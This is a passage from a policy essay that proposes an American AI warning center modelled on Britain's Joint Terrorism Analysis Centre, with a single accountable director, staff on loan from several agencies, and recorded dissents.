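Easterly's proposal comes closest to meeting the objection, because the official in it could not claim that the decision was someone else's. But that official could still blame a poor assessment, which the companies under discussion would have helped write. Easterly could fix this by having one government analyst hear from everyone and then sign the assessment.

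Britain has run a joint center on that principle since 2003. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre borrows staff from the intelligence agencies, the police and several government departments. It sits inside MI5, the domestic security service, and its head answers to MI5's director general. The center sets the national threat level for international terrorism without a vote by ministers.

Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre has made at least one judgement that looked terrible afterward. In May 2005 it lowered the threat level, and six weeks later suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Parliament's intelligence committee examined the decision and concluded that it had not been unreasonable on the evidence available. The committee could do this because it knew exactly which office had made the judgement and when, even though that office was jointly staffed.

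An American center for AI could copy this arrangement, with one director serving a fixed term and staff on loan from the CIA, the NSA, CAISI, the FBI and the Energy Department. Staff could keep using their home agencies' databases, within those agencies' legal limits, so the director would not need new powers to collect information about Americans. The director would sign every warning, record dissents and have no vote on policy.

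The agencies might still send their least useful people, or call good ones home. ODNI has just returned many of its borrowed staff. Congress could require loans of at least two years and let the director reject candidates. CAISI has only a few dozen engineers, and losing five of the best would weaken the tests the new center would depend on, so it would need extra money to replace anyone it lent.
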